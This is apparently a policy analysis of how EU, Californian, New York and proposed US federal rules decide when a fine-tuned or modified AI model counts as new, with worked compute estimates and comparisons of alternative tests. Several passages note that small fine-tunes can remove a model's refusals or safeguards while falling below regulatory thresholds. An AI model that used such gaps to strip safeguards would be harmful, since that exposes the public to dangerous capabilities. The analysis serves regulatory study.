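A regulator that wants to compare every new model with a fixed baseline has to decide which models count as new. The clinic's contractor, a six-person firm, downloaded a laboratory's weights and changed them slightly, so it now runs a model that exists nowhere else. If the law treats this as a new model, the firm may have to file some of the same paperwork with a regulator as the laboratory does. Otherwise, there may be no one who has to account for the firm's changes.

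### What the EU asks of a model's provider

The AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, even for free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as a provider. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

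As a working test, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that passes this test but can only do one job, such as transcribing speech, doesn't count as general-purpose.

Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to firms that build the model into their products, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, which can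 be before training begins.

The information owed to other firms could help the clinic's contractor a lot, but the contractor may have no right to it. Unless a model poses systemic risk, the Act exempts its provider from both documentation duties if the provider releases it under a free and open-source licence, doesn't charge for it, and publishes the weights along with information on the model's design and use. The published information must at least cover the model's capabilities and limitations, so the contractor would get some information. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) explains the exemption on the grounds that a developer no longer decides how people use its weights once it has released them. The exemption rewards developers for giving up control, as Brown's principle would if a legislature took it literally.

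A firm can also become a model's provider without training anything. If a laboratory outside the EU clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU, and a firm that got the model abroad builds it into a product for the EU market anyway, the Commission regards that firm as the provider of the whole model.

### One third of the original compute

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

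For most language models, training compute is roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with 70 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore used

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The table compares this line with the compute for further training of all the model's weights.

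| Further training | Tokens | Operations | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 of the nurses' answers, at 300 tokens each | 1.5 million | 6.3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.3 million times below |
| A much larger fine-tuning dataset | 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 50,000 times below |
| A large collection of text in a new language | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²³ | 5 times below |
| A third as much text as the laboratory used | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | On the line |

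Retraining doesn't change the number of weights, so that number cancels out of the comparison. Somebody who retrains all of a model, whatever its size, crosses the threshold only by using more than a third as much text as the original developer did.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the European Commission sets the line at a third of a legal threshold instead. That is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², if it doesn't. The 70-billion-weight model falls in the lower group, so a modifier who couldn't estimate its training compute would face a line 63 times lower than one who could. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would still use about 800 times less compute than that lower line.

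A modifier that crosses the threshold only has to document its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier takes on the full duties to notify the Commission and to evaluate and reduce risks.

### Why the Commission drew the line there

In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a European Commission spokesperson said that many European businesses modify existing models rather than develop their own, and that a small change shouldn't bring unduly heavy obligations. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission also wanted a test that small companies could apply themselves, and compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number.

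It made the threshold relative because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. Under a fixed threshold, one firm could train a small model on a huge amount of new data without reaching it, while another could exceed it by training a large model on much less.

The guidelines also give reasons why a modification of this size matters. It probably involves a lot of new data, which may include copyrighted work, and it may change the model's systemic risk in ways the original provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen.

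These reasons are convincing for the duties on copyright and training data, since more compute usually means more data. They are weaker for safety. Very large modifications may well be dangerous, but the guidelines offer no evidence that small ones are safe. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It admits that few modifications may meet the criterion at present, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

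### What falls below the line

The fine-tuning on 6,000 examples that made GPT-4o praise Nazi ideology and the few hundred fine-tuning steps that can undo a model's safeguards both use far too little compute to meet the one-third test. The training that taught Toolformer to use a search engine also falls short, at about 0.1% of the original compute. Scaffolding uses no training compute. A person who removes a model's refusals and posts the modified model would therefore not become its provider under this test, even if the modified model is very dangerous.

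Several modifications can also add up. Suppose three firms in a row train the 70-billion-weight model further, each using 30% of the original compute, which is below the one-third threshold. The finished model has had 1.9 times as much training as the original, or about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, would first have to notice the modifications. It could then still argue that the last firm made a significant change, because the one-third test is only indicative.

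When the firm fine-tunes through an API, the laboratory that provides the model may still be responsible. Under the guidelines, who counts as the modifier depends on the facts, including who controls the weights. If the laboratory controls them, the customised version may count as a later stage of its own model. The gap is therefore widest for open weights, where the firm controls its copy.

The EU in effect relies on the original developer to deal with small changes. A provider of a model with systemic risk has to keep assessing and reducing that risk for as long as the model is in use. The Commission excuses the provider from foreseeing modifications only if they are very large, so the provider should presumably anticipate smaller ones, including changes that remove the model's refusals, even if it has published the weights and can't prevent them.

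The clinic's contractor will eventually have different duties if its chatbot counts as a high-risk medical device. These apply to the finished product, regardless of how much the model was fine-tuned. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A high-risk product already on the market by then is covered only if its maker significantly changes the design afterwards. A firm that launches the chatbot in early 2028 and barely alters it could therefore avoid these duties.

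### The first months of enforcement

The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could only enforce them from a year later. The Omnibus didn't postpone enforcement. The AI Office can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

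The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the office.

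A request for information is an early step, and the European Commission describes technical discussions with providers as its first tool of choice. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) says that Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year. The EU AI Office may also be too small to supervise general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

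As a firm that builds a product on someone else's model, the contractor can complain to the Commission about the model's provider, for example for failing to supply the information it owes. The mother whose child got the wrong dose can't use the general complaints tool for this, because that tool excludes the duties of model providers. She would have to persuade the contractor to complain, and if the model qualifies for the open-source exemption, the contractor may have no missing documentation to complain about.

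### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to far fewer developers. Both concern frontier models, which SB 53 defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which in California have annual revenue above $500 million. Both states use a revenue test only for this group, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. When the two laws were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described their main shared requirement as publishing a document that explains how a developer assesses and reduces risk and protects its models.

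SB 53's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A laboratory therefore can't keep a model below 10²⁶ operations by calling the last part of its training fine-tuning. But the law covers a developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. The clinic's contractor wouldn't become a frontier developer by fine-tuning somebody else's 10²⁶-operation model on the nurses' answers. The same is probably true in New York, where the definitions are similar.

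This leaves open the loophole that Anderljung and colleagues warned about. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and trains it for another 2 × 10²⁵. The total exceeds 10²⁶, but the company supplied less than a fifth of it and would probably not be a frontier developer under California law. In the EU, the added compute would be 22% of the original, which is also below the one-third threshold.

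The state laws also define harm more narrowly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, both laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident. One fault in the original weights that led a thousand clinics to give one wrong dose each would be hard to call a single incident.

### Three federal bills, none of them law

In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the draft's heaviest duties would have applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws on how companies develop models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great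 American AI Act* (2026) warned that this provision could displace three state laws on frontier developers. Trahan's office identifies them as the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The draft would have left states free to regulate what happens once a model is in use. Fine-tuning is hard to classify under that rule, because when the contractor changes weights that the laboratory released months ago, it is both developing a model and altering one already in use. A state that wanted to regulate modifiers might have had to argue in court over which category applied.

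The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the Act's duties would depend on what a system can do and would be lightest for companies that only use other firms' tools. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

By early December there were three serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare.

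| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan's bill; Obernolte is no longer formally on it | Review by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | New bill from Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before an advanced model's release, also relying on independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, and liability for what models do to third parties |

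All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a large change since June. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, partly because evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and because the government could limit how fast capabilities grow. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and it has only one Republican supporter, which leaves it far short of a majority.

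Each proposal would eventually need a way to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, which the EU settled with its one-third rule. If a developer needs approval to release a model, a regulator has to know whether a fine-tuned copy is a new release. If developers are liable for their models' unintended actions, a court has to decide whether a model is still the original developer's after someone else has retrained it.

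### How well compute tracks ability

All these thresholds rely on a link between compute and what a model can do, but that link weakens as training becomes more efficient. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a standard estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of 3 each year from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the yearly factor at about 6. MIRI's own estimate for the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 is between 16 and 60.

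Suppose a model needed exactly 10²⁵ operations to train. Two years later, a model of equal ability would need much less:

| Yearly factor | Compute needed two years later |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 16 | 3.9 × 10²² |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

At either of MIRI's rates, the later model would be below 10²³, and the EU's working test would no longer suggest that it was a general-purpose model. MIRI's figures are much higher partly because they track whichever model has reached a given level with the least compute, and that model's developer may have learned from the leaders' work. The higher figures still matter, because these low-compute models are the ones a threshold would miss.

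Gains in training efficiency also undermine the one-third rule, even though its threshold is relative to the original model's compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of 6 a year, someone could train an equally capable model from scratch after two years with a thirty-sixth of the original compute, or about 3%. The one-third threshold is twelve times higher, so a modifier could put as much effective training into an old model as its developer did and still fall far short of counting as its provider.

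A fixed threshold could also miss the strongest model of its day. If a laboratory trained such a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, the model would not be a frontier model under SB 53. The laboratory would still be a frontier developer if it had trained any model above the threshold, but duties tied to a particular frontier model wouldn't apply to its best one. Errors in estimating compute can also affect whether a modified model counts as new. The European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, and a modifier that overestimates the original model's compute will set its own one-third threshold too high.

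Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use but can't yet test the model's abilities, so compute is a reasonable way to decide which models a regulator should look at early. It is much less useful for deciding that a model needs no further attention, which is how the one-third rule works in practice for almost everyone who modifies a model.

### Other places to draw the line

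Lawmakers could use a test other than compute to decide which modifiers to cover. The table shows how six tests apply to the clinic's contractor, a person who removes the refusals from a strong model and posts it online, and a start-up that makes a weak model far more capable by adding tools.

| Test | Clinic's contractor | Person who strips refusals | Start-up that adds tools |
|---|---|---|---|
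| More than a third of the original compute | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Safeguards knowingly weakened | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Large measured gain in ability | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Many users | Not covered | Only if the model becomes popular | Only if the product becomes popular |
| Revenue above $500 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
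| Use in a high-risk field such as medicine | Covered | Depends on the use | Depends on the use |

A test of ability comes closest to what the Commission says it cares about. The AI Act already allows the Commission to add benchmarks to its criteria for systemic risk, and the guidelines mention possibly using them to decide which models are general-purpose. But someone has to test the modified model, and the six-person firm may not know how. Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier could instead show that its version stays within the original developer's safety case. This would suit the contractor if the laboratory had tested how fine-tuning on medical answers affects its model and published the results. They also suggest that modifiers who can't work out their compute could measure the amount of fine-tuning data, but that would miss the removal of refusals for the same reason compute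 does.

Counting users identifies models whose faults would reach many people. When the Commission considers designating a model as a systemic risk, the AI Act lets it presume that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact. But this count can miss people who download open weights, because they don't have to register with the developer, and a model that helps an amateur make a toxin is dangerous even with one user.

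A revenue test is the easiest to apply and exempts every small firm. It suits rules about how a large laboratory runs its own business, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, but it does not assess the modification itself, so it would exempt both the clinic's contractor and the person who removes a model's refusals.

Teichmann would consider how far a modification changes the model's behaviour, or whether the modifier has repurposed it for a high-risk use. The second test would cover the contractor even if it had changed only the prompt. That makes sense for a wrong dose of medicine, where the setting creates much of the danger, but the test is useless against someone who posts a model without stating a purpose.

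The EU has recently tried a test of purpose for one kind of harm. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider may not put a system on the market if producing such images is its intended purpose, or if people could foreseeably and repeatedly get them "without significant technical modification" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The ability to make such images isn't enough by itself to break the rule.

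Under this rule, a company that adds a tiny adapter to an ordinary image model and sells the result for undressing people breaks the law, even though it used almost no compute. The original developer's obligations depend on what counts as a "significant" modification. Making an adapter takes some skill, but installing someone else's can take a few minutes. If a court decides that installing one is not a significant modification, the original developer may have to guard against adapters it has never seen.
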